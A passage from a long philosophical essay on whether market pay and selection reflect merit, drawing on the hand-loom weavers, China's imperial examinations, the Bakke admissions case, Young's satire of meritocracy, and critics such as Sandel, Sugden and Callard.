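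In "The Ethics of Competition" (1923), the economist Frank Knight accepted that ideal competition would pay according to marginal product, but he denied that this made the pay fair. Prices reflect what people with money want, and Knight saw no reason why their wants should measure what is good. Income also goes to whoever owns productive abilities or property, and he attributed ownership of both to "inheritance, luck, and effort, probably in that order". His argument about scarcity bears most directly on the weavers. A service can be worth nothing or a very large sum depending on how many other people can supply it, and Knight could not see why being different from other people is more meritorious than being like them. He made an exception for abilities developed through effort that others refused to make.

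The exception helps the weavers very little. A boy who learned to weave in 1790 and one who learned in 1815 may have made the same effort, but the first had a much better career. Knight's argument is strong against anyone who thinks pay should reward effort. Someone who thinks it should reward contribution can answer that a scarce service helps people more than one they can easily get elsewhere, and that helping people earns the reward, however the helper came by the ability. To rebut that answer, Knight needs the further premise that such luck cancels desert.

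The economist Friedrich Hayek defended markets without claiming that they reward merit. In chapter 6 of *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he used "merit" to mean whatever makes a person's conduct praiseworthy, which is narrower than the qualities that fit someone for a job. David Hume had used the word in a similar way, writing that "the external performance has no merit" and that we must look within for the moral quality (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Hayek contrasted merit with the value of a person's work to others. He thought that a free society pays for value, that value has no necessary connection to merit, and that trying to make pay follow merit would be a mistake.

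One of Hayek's reasons was that nobody can observe merit reliably. To reward it, an official would have to know how hard each person had tried, what obstacles they had faced and how sensibly they had used what they knew. Another was that people who depended on such judgements could no longer decide for themselves what was worth attempting. He also argued that we want people to be as useful as possible with as little sacrifice as possible, and therefore with as little merit as possible. A man who worked sixteen hours a day at a hand-loom in 1834 had great merit in Hayek's sense. If employers had paid him for it, he would have had good reason to stay at the loom and to teach his children to weave.

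Hayek openly gave up the claim that people deserve their market pay, if deserving it means having earned it by praiseworthy conduct. He suspected that a society where everyone believed incomes matched merit would be harder for the unsuccessful to bear. Labouchere took much the same position in 1835, when he called the weavers meritorious but thought that raising their wages by law would make their misery worse.

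Another defender of markets could keep the claim by saying that people deserve pay for the value they provide to others. Hayek's arguments don't rule this out, since they show only that pay fails to track praiseworthy conduct, which someone who bases desert on contribution already accepts. But they don't support it either. His case rests on what people can know, freedom, and the usefulness of wages in drawing people towards work that others want, all of which could hold even if every weaver deserved 26 shillings.

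If we stop judging wages by desert, the rich lose a claim as well as the weavers. High earners can still object that a tax would discourage useful work or restrict their freedom, but not that it takes what they deserve. Those objections are compatible with help that does not alter wages, and Hayek himself accepted a guaranteed minimum outside the market.

### Who made the cloth?

The argument so far has assumed that each worker makes a separate, measurable contribution. In the economy with 100 workers and 100 units of equipment, output was 200. It would be zero without the workers and zero without the equipment, so one could credit all 200 to either. Crediting both in full would add up to 400, twice the actual output.

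Paying each worker and each unit of equipment its marginal product avoids this difficulty. Workers receive 100 in total and the owners of the equipment receive 100. Nothing is left over because the formula assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both inputs would double the output. Amartya Sen objected in the 1980s that this does not establish who produced what. He argued that an employer can use marginal product to decide whether to hire one more worker, but that production is a joint process, and facts about the last worker cannot show how much of the output each participant produced.

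No share of output goes to technology in this division, either. When A rose from 2 to 3, output rose by 100, and the workers and the owners of equipment took 50 each. Inventors sometimes earn money from patents, but patents expire, and much useful knowledge was never patented. In *Unjust Deserts* (2008), Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly use this to argue against large fortunes. They cite the economist Robert Solow's 1957 estimate that technical change accounted for about seven-eighths of the growth in American output per hour between 1909 and 1949. They argue that if most of what people produce today comes from knowledge that earlier generations left behind, nobody alive can claim to have earned more than a small part of that output, and society as a whole has a claim to much of the rest.

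The power loom illustrates their point. Cartwright got the idea from French clockwork figures, but his loom failed. Horrocks drove the loom with a crank, Thomas Johnson invented the machine for stiffening the yarn, and Richard Roberts's improvements of 1822 raised the average speed to about 76 crossings a minute. The woman who minded two such looms, the mill owner and the steam engine's builders all contributed to every yard of cloth, and nobody could say what fraction was due to each.

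Someone who defends reward by contribution can reply that desert concerns the ratio between people's shares, as it did for Aristotle, and does not require anyone to have made anything alone. Lane and Rory, the gardeners in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, did not invent gardening or create the soil. But they inherited these things equally, and Lane contributed twice as much as Rory, so Lane should get twice as much of the harvest. The defender can also accept that part of the harvest belongs to everyone, and propose taxing that part and dividing the rest by contribution.

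This seems to me the best answer available, and it works well for two hand weavers in the same village.

 

Contribution is a less clear measure of desert when people use different tools, which is the case the contingency argument is about. A woman with two of Roberts's looms wove at about 152 crossings a minute, against 65 for a good hand weaver. If desert follows the amount of cloth, she deserved more than twice his pay, but the difference lay mostly in the looms. A defender of market pay could compare what each would have produced with the same equipment. But that would often favour the hand weaver, whose market wage was collapsing, so it would no longer be a defence of market pay.

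### Insuring the value of a skill

Ronald Dworkin's work on equality suggests a way to decide what a society owes to displaced workers without first deciding what they deserve. He imagined a fair insurance market in which everyone has the same money to spend and insurers offer everyone the same terms. People know the average risk of a misfortune, but not whether their own risk is higher. One of his examples is a disease that strikes at random after the age of forty, in a community where everyone is younger. If people have a fair chance to buy cover, those who decline it have no complaint when they fall ill.

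No real market meets these conditions, so governments have to estimate what insurance people would have bought. Taxes then replace premiums, and public benefits replace payouts. In *Automation, unemployment, and insurance*, the political philosopher Tom Parr (2022) applies this reasoning to workers who lose their jobs to machines. He considers it appropriate because people's skills depend heavily on luck, including their native talents, families and schools.

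Suppose ten workers each earn 20 shillings a week and know that a machine will soon cut one worker's wage to 6 shillings, but not whose. If the other nine each give that worker a shilling a week, he will have 15. The scheme doesn't change the average income, but most people would probably prefer a small certain loss to a one-in-ten chance of poverty.

In Parr's view, people work mainly for the income, but nearly all also value the company, the social standing and the chance to become good at something. He therefore thinks most would choose insurance that included retraining and job-creation policies as well as unemployment benefits. He doubts that they would choose taxes on automation unless machines were displacing workers much faster than they do now, because these taxes would deprive everyone of cheaper goods and, often, more pleasant work.

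For the weavers, this approach would have favoured Bowring's advice to change trades over Maxwell's wage boards, but with public money to support the change. The committee of 1811 feared that grants would upset the balance between trades. This approach partly answers that fear, because retraining helps people leave a declining trade. Hickson's old weavers were past retraining and would have needed an income. Men who took up the loom after 1815, when pay was already falling, are a harder case because they might seem to have taken a gamble, though some had few other choices.

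Nobody in Lancashire ever bought such a policy, so one may ask why a hypothetical contract should oblige taxpayers to pay. Parr answers that it shows what people would have had under fair conditions, and that it relies on their own attitudes to risk instead of a government's opinion about the value of work. Any estimate of what they would have chosen is partly a guess, and Parr accepts that governments would have to rely on averages. He treats the result as a minimum that other considerations, such as self-respect, might raise.

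Under such a scheme, a mill owner would pay the premium whether or not she deserved her profits, and a weaver could claim without proving that his cloth was worth more than the market paid. But the scheme would not reward good weaving, because a careful weaver and a careless one with the same cover and the same loss would receive the same amount.

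## Imperial examinations and medical school admissions

Nobody chose what a hand weaver's skill should be worth, but governments and universities often decide which qualities they want and then test people for them. If technology determines what counts as merit, it ought to affect these tests too. China's civil service examinations are a good case to study because they began in AD 605 and lasted, with interruptions, for 1,300 years.

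### What the Chinese examinations tested

Before the examinations, most men entered the Chinese bureaucracy through family connections. The Ming and Qing dynasties, which ruled from 1368 to 1911, made the examinations the main route into the elite. Candidates had to master the Four Books and the Five Classics, the core texts of Confucianism, including the sayings of Confucius, a collection of odes and a chronicle. They wrote their answers as eight-legged essays, a rigid form with eight sections.

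In *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability*, the economists Bai and Jia (2016) studied what happened when the examination system ended. The 2015 version of their paper describes how the system worked. About two million men registered for each round of the entry-level examination, and the about 30,000 who passed joined the lower gentry. They paid no taxes, magistrates could not have them beaten, and they could earn a living as teachers, secretaries to officials or managers of local affairs. Provincial and national examinations led to government posts, and more than 90% of the highest Qing officials held the top degree.

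The state took fairness seriously. Clerks copied out every essay so that examiners could not recognise the handwriting, and in 1781 the emperor executed 56 officials in one province for selling degrees. Almost any man could in principle enter as often as he liked, but a family of five needed about an acre and a half of land to support one candidate, according to one estimate, and only 30% to 40% of households had that much. Clans sometimes paid for promising boys from poor families.

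Imperial China chose officials, including tax collectors and judges, by testing their knowledge of ancient books. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the Confucian reasoning. Government exists to promote the well-being and virtue of the people. Officials do this by making wise decisions and setting an example, so they need both talent and virtue, and noble birth guarantees neither. The classics taught what Confucians thought a virtuous person should know. But a man could write a fine essay on duty to parents and neglect his own, so even on Confucian assumptions the examination was only indirect evidence of merit.

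These reasons for giving power to the right people depend on the good that such people will do. The Confucian philosopher Mencius also appealed to consequences when he defended inequality on the grounds that nobody would make a fine shoe if it sold for the same price as a rough one.

Brouwer notes that Mencius, in the fourth century BC, also held that those who use their minds should rule, rather than those who use their muscles. This fits badly with Bruenig's history, in which intelligence takes over from strength after industrialisation. Most people in imperial China did heavy farm work, yet for centuries the best route to high status was through study. Bruenig is writing about production, and officials did not farm. But the degree brought income and tax exemption as well as rank, so learning paid well in an economy that depended largely on physical labour.

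The curriculum also outlasted major economic changes. Under the Ming and Qing, farmers adopted sweet potatoes and maize from the Americas, foreign silver flowed in, and the population grew several times over, but candidates kept studying the same books. Changes to the content of the examinations had little to do with tools. In the 1070s the reforming minister Wang Anshi replaced poetry with essays on the meaning of the classics, and in the 1750s the Qing court began requiring a poem again. Technology probably had more effect on who could compete, because woodblock printing made the books cheaper.

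### Why the examinations ended

Between 1839 and 1895 China lost wars to Britain, France and Japan. Many intellectuals blamed the examinations, which favoured men who were "obedient to their elders" over men with technical knowledge or political ability, and ignored science and engineering. The court relaxed the essay format in 1901, and in January 1904 it approved a plan to phase the examinations out over ten years. Then Japan defeated Russia, and Chinese officials gave much of the credit to Japan's schools. On 2 September 1905 the Empress Dowager Cixi endorsed a memorandum that abolished the examinations at every level. The memorandum acknowledged that China lacked the money and teachers for enough modern schools, but argued that students would never take modern subjects seriously while the old degrees were still on offer.

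The reform partly supports the view that technology determines what counts as merit, since steamships and modern guns had exposed the limits of a classical education. But the reformers wanted a well-governed state, which had always been the purpose of the examinations, and they argued that other knowledge now served that purpose better. Industrial technology did not dictate which knowledge that was. Britain, then the most industrial country in the world, began choosing administrators for India by open examination in 1855, and it gave more marks for Latin and Greek than for the natural sciences.

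The change also affected who could acquire merit. The new system valued a foreign education, which rich families could buy for their sons but most others could not. A scholar of modest means had stood a better chance under the old rules.

Bai and Jia wanted to know whether men who lost that chance turned to revolution. The court had given each prefecture a quota of successful candidates. Quotas came in lumps (8, 12, 15 or 20 in most cases) and hardly changed as populations grew, so some prefectures had many more places per head than others. If lost hopes mattered, abolition should have had a larger effect where places had been plentiful. In simplified form, the economists estimated

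R = β × ln(q) × Post + prefecture effects + year effects + controls

where R is 1 if anyone from the prefecture joined a revolutionary group that year and 0 otherwise, q is the quota per million people, and Post is 1 in 1905 and 1906 and 0 before. The prefecture effects remove lasting differences between places, and the year effects remove changes that affected the whole country. What remains, β, measures how much more closely revolution was linked to quotas after abolition than before.

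The data covered 262 prefectures and 1,277 known revolutionaries between 1900 and 1906. After the exams were abolished, the probability that a prefecture produced a revolutionary in a given year rose by 7.7 percentage points more in prefectures with about twice the quota per head. This is a large effect, since the average probability was 16%. Prefectures with about twice the quota also had a 5-percentage-point higher probability of an early uprising in the revolution of 1911, against an average of 15%.

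Quotas did not predict where the Boxer Rebellion of 1899–1901 broke out, which suggests that places with high quotas were not simply more rebellious. The results also held when the economists used only the variation in quotas that came from geography (places with many small rivers had more counties, and each county got its own quota) or from short-run changes in examination success before the quota system existed.

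Revolutionaries founded their largest organisation, the Revolutionary Alliance, in August 1905, so some of the rise in membership that year would have happened even without abolition. Quotas predicted who joined the Alliance only after 2 September, but there are just two months of earlier records to compare. County records from Guangdong province are stronger evidence, because they go back to 1894 and show no link with quotas until the year of abolition.

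Bai and Jia think frustrated hope is the best explanation. Places that sent more students to Japan also produced more revolutionaries, but that link was no stronger after 1905 than before, so modern ideas cannot account for the change. This suggests that people can be deeply attached to one definition of merit, especially when they have spent years trying to meet it, though it doesn't imply that the frustrated candidates deserved office.

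### Sen on merit and the good society

Amartya Sen argued in "Merit and Justice" (2000) that merit is a derivative idea, because we cannot say which actions are meritorious until we have some view of what a good society would be like. We might then reward an action for its good results, to encourage more of the same, or for its own quality, whatever its results.

If learning and self-discipline are admirable in themselves, a man who had mastered the classics by 1904 had just as much merit in 1906, after the imperial examinations were abolished. But if these qualities earn a reward because they lead to good government, his merit depended on whether they still led to it, and the reformers thought they did not.

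Some evidence suggests that the examinations did good in a way the reformers overlooked. Local gentry who misbehaved risked losing their chance of a higher degree, and abolition removed that threat. Hao, Liu, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *The Making of Bad Gentry*, found that after abolition, protests against local elites became more common in prefectures with higher quotas. Protests are only a rough measure of bad government, but the finding suggests that a reward can improve how people behave while they hope for it, even if the knowledge it requires is useless.

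Sen thought that most modern defences of merit justify rewarding it by the results, and that their supporters often miss two implications. If the point of a reward is to encourage useful actions, nobody has a claim to more of it than that purpose requires. And if a good society would have less inequality, a reward that increases inequality has a drawback to weigh against its benefits.

On Sen's account, technology can change which actions have good results, but it does not determine which results are good. So Sen agrees with Bruenig that what counts as merit is contingent, but he thinks it depends first on people's values and only then on their technology.

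### Bakke and the Davis medical school

A dispute about values of this kind reached the American courts in the 1970s. Allan Bakke, a white man in his thirties, applied twice to the medical school of the University of California at Davis. The school had 100 places a year and set aside 16 for disadvantaged applicants from minority groups. According to the summary of the Supreme Court's *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978), each committee member gave an applicant up to 100 points, based on interviews, grades, a national admissions test, letters of recommendation and other activities. In 1973 Bakke scored 468 out of 500, but applicants considered that late in the process needed 470. In 1974 he scored 549 out of 600. The school rejected him both times and gave reserved places to people with much lower scores.

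Many commentators thought Bakke had a right to be judged on merit alone. Ronald Dworkin replied in The New York Review of Books in November 1977, before the Court had ruled. He argued that if merit meant a score on an intelligence test, no medical school had ever selected on merit alone. If it meant whatever makes someone a useful doctor, then what counted as merit depended on what makes doctors useful. He denied that any set of abilities is "merit" in the abstract. Quick hands count in a surgeon, he wrote, because they help him serve the public, "and for no other reason". He made his remark about black skin as "merit" in a doctor on the same grounds.

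Dworkin thought that being Black could make a doctor more useful. In 1970 only 2.1% of American doctors were Black, and he believed that white doctors were unlikely to serve Black patients well and that many Black patients did not trust them. He also pointed out that two other medical schools had turned Bakke down because of his age. Those schools had treated youth as a qualification even though, like race, it is not a virtue. A student who starts at 33 will probably practise for fewer years than one who starts at 21.

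How much race helped was a question of fact, and Justice Lewis Powell found "virtually no evidence in the record" that the programme would improve care in neglected communities (Street Law, *Regents of UC v. Bakke / Excerpts from the Opinion*, 2020). In June 1978 the Court ordered Davis to admit Bakke and struck down the reserved places, though it allowed universities to consider race in other ways. It overturned that permission in 2023, in a decision about Harvard and the University of North Carolina. These rulings were about what the law allows, and a trait can be useful in a job even if the law forbids selecting for it.

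Dworkin compared Bakke's disappointment to that of people whose small businesses fail when the government builds a better road somewhere else. These owners deserve sympathy but have no right to stop the road. He thought they had a stronger complaint than Bakke, because they had invested more and had better reason to expect to stay in business. China's examination candidates were in much the same position as the owners. After decades of study, they had a good case for the ten-year transition the court first promised, but not for requiring the government to keep testing knowledge it no longer wanted.

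Dworkin gave up part of his claim in *Affirmative Action*, a chapter of his 2000 book *Sovereign Virtue*. He wrote that a quiz show rewards what people know and a medal for bravery rewards what they have done, but a sensible patient chooses a doctor for what she will do next, and her past cures matter only as evidence of that. He thought universities should choose applicants on the same forward-looking basis, so being Black could still be a qualification, though he no longer called it a merit.

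So Dworkin withdrew the word "merit" but still supported the policy. The change matters because calling a trait a merit usually implies some credit to the person who has it, and being useful to a university's plans does not. *The Pimple on Adonis's Nose*, a dialogue about merit in American admissions, describes the common view he was resisting, that past achievement entitles an applicant to a superior education. Dworkin could agree that a hard-working student deserves her high grades, but on his view they give her a claim to a place only if they show that she will contribute more than other applicants.

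### When merit depends on other people's reactions

Thomas Mulligan's case of Daryl and John poses a problem for Dworkin's original position. Suppose Daryl could make 12 widgets an hour among decent people and John could make 10, but the factory's racist workers hide Daryl's tools, so he makes only 8. If quick hands are a merit purely because of their results, then being white is also a merit in this factory. Mulligan holds that an employer who hires John for the sake of output may have a reason to do so, but is hiring the less meritorious man.

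Philosophers use the term *reaction qualification* for a trait that affects someone's work only through other people's responses to it. Brouwer gives the example of a transgender woman who is the best applicant for a job, although hiring her would lose the company customers who prefer to avoid transgender people. He describes a view of merit on which she should get the job, because being transgender does not affect how well she can do it.

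Meritocrats can't disregard other people's reactions altogether, though, because a comedian has to make people laugh and a teacher has to hold a class's attention. They could draw the line by asking whether people are responding to how someone does the work. Audiences laugh at a comedian's jokes and timing, but Daryl's colleagues would hide his tools however well he made widgets. Some cases would still be hard to classify, such as a salesman whose customers trust him because of his accent.

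This test also counts against Dworkin's doctor. If patients trust him before he has examined anyone, they are responding to his race, not his medicine. Dworkin therefore needed another way to distinguish the doctor from John. In 2000 he considered a law school that rejects Black applicants because local firms do not welcome Black lawyers, and he objected on two grounds. First, everyone has a right to be treated as equally worthy of concern and respect, which a school violates when it relies on other people's prejudice against an applicant's race. Second, a university may not adopt a goal that reinforces racial stratification. He thought neither objection applied to a programme like Davis's, because it expressed no contempt for white people and aimed to make race less important. That may be a good defence of the programme, but it concerns which traits an institution may justly use, and does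 not make the doctor's race a merit.

Daryl's surroundings lower his output while his skill stays the same, which is roughly what happened to the hand-loom weavers. If Daryl keeps his merit, it is hard to see why they should have lost theirs. Daryl's colleagues wrong him, which a power loom cannot do to a weaver, but this affects what the factory ought to do, not how good anyone is at his job. The best hand weaver in Bolton in 1834 was still the best, and a manufacturer who needed a hand weaver had the same reason to choose him as before.

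### What a job's purpose settles

In *Merit and meritocracy* (1978), the philosopher Norman Daniels asks why being best at a job should give a person any claim to it. In his view, the merits that matter are abilities relevant to the job, and people should be selected by them because this raises productivity.

Under this justification, the better candidate can lose the job, as Daniels illustrated with two workers, Jack and Jill. The numbers here are invented. Jill would produce 10 units in job A and 9 in job B, while Jack would produce 8 in A and 2 in B. Both would rather have A. With Jill in A and Jack in B, they produce 12 units. If they swap, they produce 17. Efficiency therefore requires giving job A to Jack, although Jill is better at it. Anyone who thinks this wrongs Jill must believe that her ability gives her a claim to the job, apart from its benefits to everyone else.

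Alan Goldman tried to combine the two ideas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Meritocracy*, he argued that society has a right to the benefits of hiring by merit, and that the best applicant deserves the job partly for that reason. His argument works well when one employer fills one post. It gives little support to Jill's claim, because society gains more if she takes the other job.

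Even so, Daniels's approach explains how merit can survive a change in technology. Suppose a hospital buys a robot that steadies a surgeon's instruments, so that quick hands matter less and good judgement matters more. The hospital should now promote some surgeons it would once have passed over, but it is still looking for the people who will treat patients best. The purpose of the job determines what counts as merit in general terms, and technology affects which skills qualify. The hospital need not believe that good judgement would have been just as valuable with older instruments, so the contingency argument gives it no reason to hire differently.

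Purposes can also change, and people can disagree about them, as they did at Davis. A purpose can justify giving someone a position without justifying the privileges attached to it. If the classics did teach men to govern, that was a reason to make a learned man a magistrate, but not to spare him taxes and beatings unless the state needed these privileges to attract good candidates. With about two million men competing for 30,000 places, the state could probably have offered less.

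## Michael Young's imagined Britain of 2034

The Chinese examinations chose a small class of officials, while birth and custom determined who did most other work. In *The Rise of the Meritocracy*, Young (1958) imagined a Britain that tests everyone throughout their lives. His narrator, a complacent sociologist who belongs to the elite, is writing shortly before a general strike planned for May 2034 and doesn't quite understand why anyone would object to how the country works.

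The narrator's history begins with a claim much like Bruenig's: "The soil grows castes; the machine makes classes." Inheritance suited farming, because people took better care of land that their grandchildren would own, and children who grew up on it learned its peculiarities early. Industry needed able people from any family, but in his account this need was not enough to end nepotism. He admits that Britain had been industrial for over a century before it did so, and he blames the delay on reverence for the aristocracy and on parents' determination to help their own children. Reform came only when foreign competition, in war and in trade, made the waste of talent too damaging, and when socialists had turned people against inherited advantage.

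### Intelligence plus effort

The narrator's formula for merit is I + E = M, where I is intelligence and E is effort. "The lazy genius is not one," he adds, but this doesn't follow from the formula. If each quality is scored out of 10, a lazy genius with 10 for intelligence and 0 for effort has the same total as someone with 5 for each. Multiplying the scores would give 0 and 25, which is closer to what he means. Effort has little to do with rank anyway. Employers measure it with time and motion studies and adjust wages accordingly, but members of the elite need an IQ of at least 125.

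Young's narrator says the IQ tests pick out "the qualities needed to benefit from a higher education", which psychologists call intelligence only for convenience. The evidence that the tests work is that high scorers do well at grammar schools (selective state schools), at university and in later life. What counts as merit therefore depends on what the schools teach. The old private schools had examined boys in Latin but not in science, and when they changed their curriculum, they also changed which children counted as promising.

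The state pays grammar-school pupils to stay at school, and from 1972 they earn about 60% more than they would in industry. By 1989 grammar schools have one teacher for every ten pupils, while secondary modern schools, for children with IQs of 81 to 115, have one for every twenty. Better state schools and taxes on wealth weaken private schools until even Eton selects by merit. Children take tests at seven, nine, eleven, thirteen and fifteen. Adults can ask to be retested every five years, and a better score replaces the old one on their records. Test scores also replace seniority at work, so some ageing judges become taxi drivers.

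### Machines and the less able

Factories had long divided work between skilled people, who designed and maintained the machines, and operators, who fed them. The more engineers simplified an operator's job, the more easily a machine could do it. In Young's story, automation therefore complements high intelligence and replaces routine labour, first in factories and then in offices and shops. In 1988 an official committee finds that about a third of adults are unemployable in the ordinary economy. The government responds mainly by training them as servants for the clever, whose time is too valuable for housework. By the turn of the century the Home Help Corps has more than ten million members. Employers must pay a set wage, provide sanitary living space and give two evenings off a week.

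The lower classes also can no longer blame their position on a lack of opportunity. In the 1950s, birth and ability both affected who got ahead, so a manager could not be certain that he was the best man for the job, and a labourer could tell himself that he had never had a proper chance. Repeated testing has removed this uncertainty, and the narrator concedes that "the inferior man has no ready buttress for his self-regard". Society offers some substitutes. Secondary modern schools teach children to admire strength and sport, an outlook he calls the Mythos of Muscularity. Adults can hope that they will do better in the next test, or that their children will. Workers also spend their days among people with similar scores, so they are less often reminded of their position.

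### The manifesto and the revolt

A group of dissident intellectuals publishes a manifesto against this. According to the World Socialist Movement's *Book Review*, they want people to value one another for kindliness, courage and generosity as well as for intelligence and education, which they believe would produce a classless society. They also redefine equality of opportunity as an equal chance to develop one's own talents, whatever they are, instead of an equal chance to rise socially. Schools would give the arts and manual skills as much prominence as science.

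By 2000 psychologists can reliably predict a child's adult intelligence from the age of nine, and by 2020 from the age of three. Soon they can predict it before birth, using the scores of the child's ancestors. Most clever children now have clever parents, and some Conservatives conclude that the elite may as well be hereditary. The narrator objects that exceptional parents tend to have less exceptional children. He cites the psychologist Hans Eysenck, who put the average IQ of people in the higher professions at around 150 and that of their children at slightly over 120. If the children's scores spread evenly around that average, more than half would score below 125.

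The Conservatives' proposal turns discontent into a crisis. Women from the elite, many of whom had to interrupt their careers to raise children, lead a Populist movement whose rank and file are mostly working men. In May 2033 crowds gut the Ministry of Education and domestic servants walk out. The narrator expects the strike planned for the first anniversary of these events to have little effect. In a closing note, his publishers explain that he died in the violence before he could correct his proofs.

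Young's satire describes a coherent way for technology to encourage open competition at first and later undermine it. Once a test can identify the winners in infancy, there is little left to learn from having people compete. As a satire, though, it is not evidence about how economies develop.

### From insult to compliment

Young claimed to have invented the word "meritocracy", but three other English academics, Jean Floud, Alan Fox and Paul Lamartine Yates, used it in print in 1956. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says his claim could be true, since all four moved in similar left-wing circles. It rejects a rival claim that the word first appeared in a "1954" essay by Hannah Arendt, which came out in 1958 and contained the word only in later reprints.

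By the end of the century politicians were using the word, or the idea, as praise. Prospect's *A story of justice* quotes Tony Blair, then prime minister, promising a society "genuinely based on merit and the equal worth of all". Young (2001), in *Down with meritocracy*, complained that he had meant his book as a warning and that Blair had probably not read it. He still thought it sensible to give individual jobs to the people who would do them best, but he objected when people with one kind of merit became a class closed to everyone else.

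The American sociologist Daniel Bell (1972), in *On meritocracy and equality*, began with Young's fable but defended much of what Young mocked. He believed the United States was becoming a post-industrial society, in which most people provide services and new technology comes mainly from theoretical knowledge. He argued that such an economy is inherently meritocratic because its important jobs need technical skills that people acquire through higher education. He thought a just meritocracy could honour people whose peers recognised their achievements, without demeaning everyone else.

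Bell therefore accepted a version of Bruenig's history half a century before Bruenig and drew no sceptical conclusion from it. His argument gives a good reason to hire engineers who understand engines. It helps much less in deciding how much more an engineer should earn than a cleaner, or whether every job that requires a degree really needs one. The century of industrial nepotism in Young's history also suggests that an economy can need skilled leaders for a long time without getting them.

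### Losing a fair competition

In 1967 the American political theorist John Schaar argued that fair competition would merely replace older elites with an "oligarchy of merit". He pointed out that equality of opportunity offers people an equal chance to develop only those talents that their society happens to prize. Anyone who adopts it as an ideal has already accepted the society's ranking of talents. This is close to the contingency argument, except that Schaar emphasised a society's values more than its technology.

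The Harvard philosopher Michael Sandel developed the objection in *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020). Lenfield (2020) reports in *Michael Sandel’s “The Tyranny of Merit” reviewed by Spencer Lenfield* that Sandel thinks even a perfect meritocracy would be neither desirable nor sustainable. His main concern is how it makes people feel. Those who believe they succeeded fairly take the credit and look down on the rest, while those who failed are told that the competition was fair. Sandel finds this attitude in politicians' promise that people can go as far as their talent and hard work will take them. The economist Robert Sugden (2022), in *Markets, merit and the dignity of labour*, disagrees with much of the book but accepts this point. He writes that the promise is no comfort to a man in a declining industrial town whose skills nobody wants, because working harder will not help him.

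Sandel's remedy starts from the claim that successful people owe much of their success to luck. They did nothing to deserve their native talents or to deserve living in a society that prizes those talents (his example is a basketball star). He infers that they should be humbler about their success and feel more obligation to people who were less lucky.

The inference is reasonable, but it does not show that their rewards are undeserved, since a sprinter can deserve her medal without thinking she is a better person than the runners she beat.

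The evidence for pride and humiliation is mixed. In *A More Perfect Meritocracy*, the philosopher Agnes Callard (2020) notes that Sandel himself describes great distress among students at elite universities, which does not look like hubris. She adds that people who blamed themselves for failing would feel shame or depression more than resentment. Sandel also draws on the sociologist Arlie Russell Hochschild's study of working people in rural Louisiana. In a passage that Sugden quotes, she describes their sense of slipping backward "through no fault of your own". They felt that nobody saw or honoured them, but had not concluded that they deserved this. Deaths from suicide, drugs and alcohol among Americans without degrees look more like the despair that Young imagined. Even so, *Is Meritocracy Just?*, a review in the *Journal of Democracy*, points out that these deaths do not show that competition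 for elite colleges causes working-class misery.

### Markets without merit

In Sugden's view, Sandel blames markets for a promise that their defenders don't make. None of the politicians' speeches Sandel examines mentions the market, and several offer only a fair chance of success. He devotes two chapters to admission to universities such as Harvard, a non-profit that creates and trades on the scarcity of its places. Hayek, his main opponent among defenders of markets, denied that pay follows merit. Sandel replies that this hardly matters, since high earners can be just as proud of their economic value as of their merit. Sugden answers that a wage reflects what buyers will pay, and that economists who report this are not passing moral judgement. Sugden is right about Hayek, but people can take a low wage as a judgement on them even if nobody meant it that way.

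Sugden is more persuasive about Sandel's alternative. Sandel wants citizens to deliberate about the true value of different kinds of work, and he considers health care morally more important than slot machines. Sugden imagines Rosie, who cleans a hospital, and Sally, who cleans a casino hotel equally well. Sandel's standard implies that Sally's work is less admirable, and telling her so would do little for her dignity. The standard would also be difficult to apply. An Uber driver usually can't know whether the purpose of a passenger's journey is admirable, only that the passenger is willing to pay for it. And Bill Gates may well contribute thousands of times more to the common good than his gardener does, so if large differences in true contribution are humiliating, no modern economy can avoid humiliation.

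Sugden argues that the dignity of work comes from exchange. A worker makes something other people want, and the wage lets him pay his own way. Gates and the gardener can respect each other on these terms without comparing their contributions. Sugden proposes fair chances for everyone, a way for all who can work to earn a decent living, and social insurance that covers even people who can't work. None of these requires the government to rank people by merit.

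### Credit without blame

Callard thinks we can keep rewards for merit if we stop punishing failure. She argues that attributing mental illness to genes does no harm, because a person's condition is either normal or worse than normal. Achievement can also be better than normal, and we want to give credit when it is. We can admire an athlete's years of training without blaming everyone who never became an athlete. Her academic friends treat one another this way, sympathising when one of them fails to find a job and offering congratulations when one succeeds.

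She applies the same asymmetry to money. She thinks everyone should have a decent life, and that some people deserve more because of what they have achieved, even if others never had the chance to achieve it. In a sales contest in the film *Glengarry Glen Ross*, first prize is a Cadillac, second prize is a set of steak knives, and third prize is being fired. Callard doesn't object to giving the winner a Cadillac, but she does object to firing whoever comes third.

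If Callard is right, programmers can still claim credit even if they were lucky that their skills were in demand, and a displaced weaver has nothing to be ashamed of. This raises the question of why luck should excuse failure completely but take nothing away from success. She replies that praise and blame are ethical questions, which we answer by deciding what kind of society we want. That is a good defence of generous praise but a weaker one of large incomes, because deciding to congratulate someone does not establish that they deserve more money.

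Unlike most employers and strangers, her friends also have reasons to value one another that have nothing to do with their careers. Young's servants have a guaranteed wage, a room and free evenings, but they still know that people in their country consider them inferior. A minimum standard of living would therefore not be enough to keep their meritocracy from being punitive.

### More meritocracy

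Thomas Mulligan defends meritocracy without reservation. He holds that justice is entirely a matter of desert, whereas David Miller treats desert as one part of justice, alongside need and equality. In Mulligan's theory, a society gives people what they deserve by establishing equal opportunity and then judging them on their merits alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his most prominent argument is that people of different classes, political views and cultures find this intuitively just.

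Mulligan blames present harms on too little meritocracy. Sandel treats the obsession with elite degrees as a feature of the system, but Mulligan considers it a violation of meritocracy. He thinks a Harvard education is not much better than one from the University of Massachusetts, yet it brings far greater rewards. Most of that difference, he argues, is economic rent. Removing such rents would take money mainly from the very rich, and his meritocracy would also allow little or no inherited wealth.

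This is a good reply to someone who blames merit for the privileges of Harvard graduates. It does not help Young's servants, whose country has already closed most of these loopholes. The better Mulligan's reforms worked, the fewer excuses unsuccessful people would have. He could answer that a just result may still be painful, and that people who lose fairly are disappointed but not wronged. Sandel's complaint about humiliation would still hold, but the humiliation would be a harm that comes with justice rather than evidence of injustice.

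### Would it help to blame technology?

Suppose a teacher tells one of Young's servants that his low score matters only because of the machines of his time, and that in 1800 his strength would have earned him a living and some respect. This gives him back the excuse that he was born in the wrong century. It also narrows the judgement against him from being inferior to being of little use to this economy.

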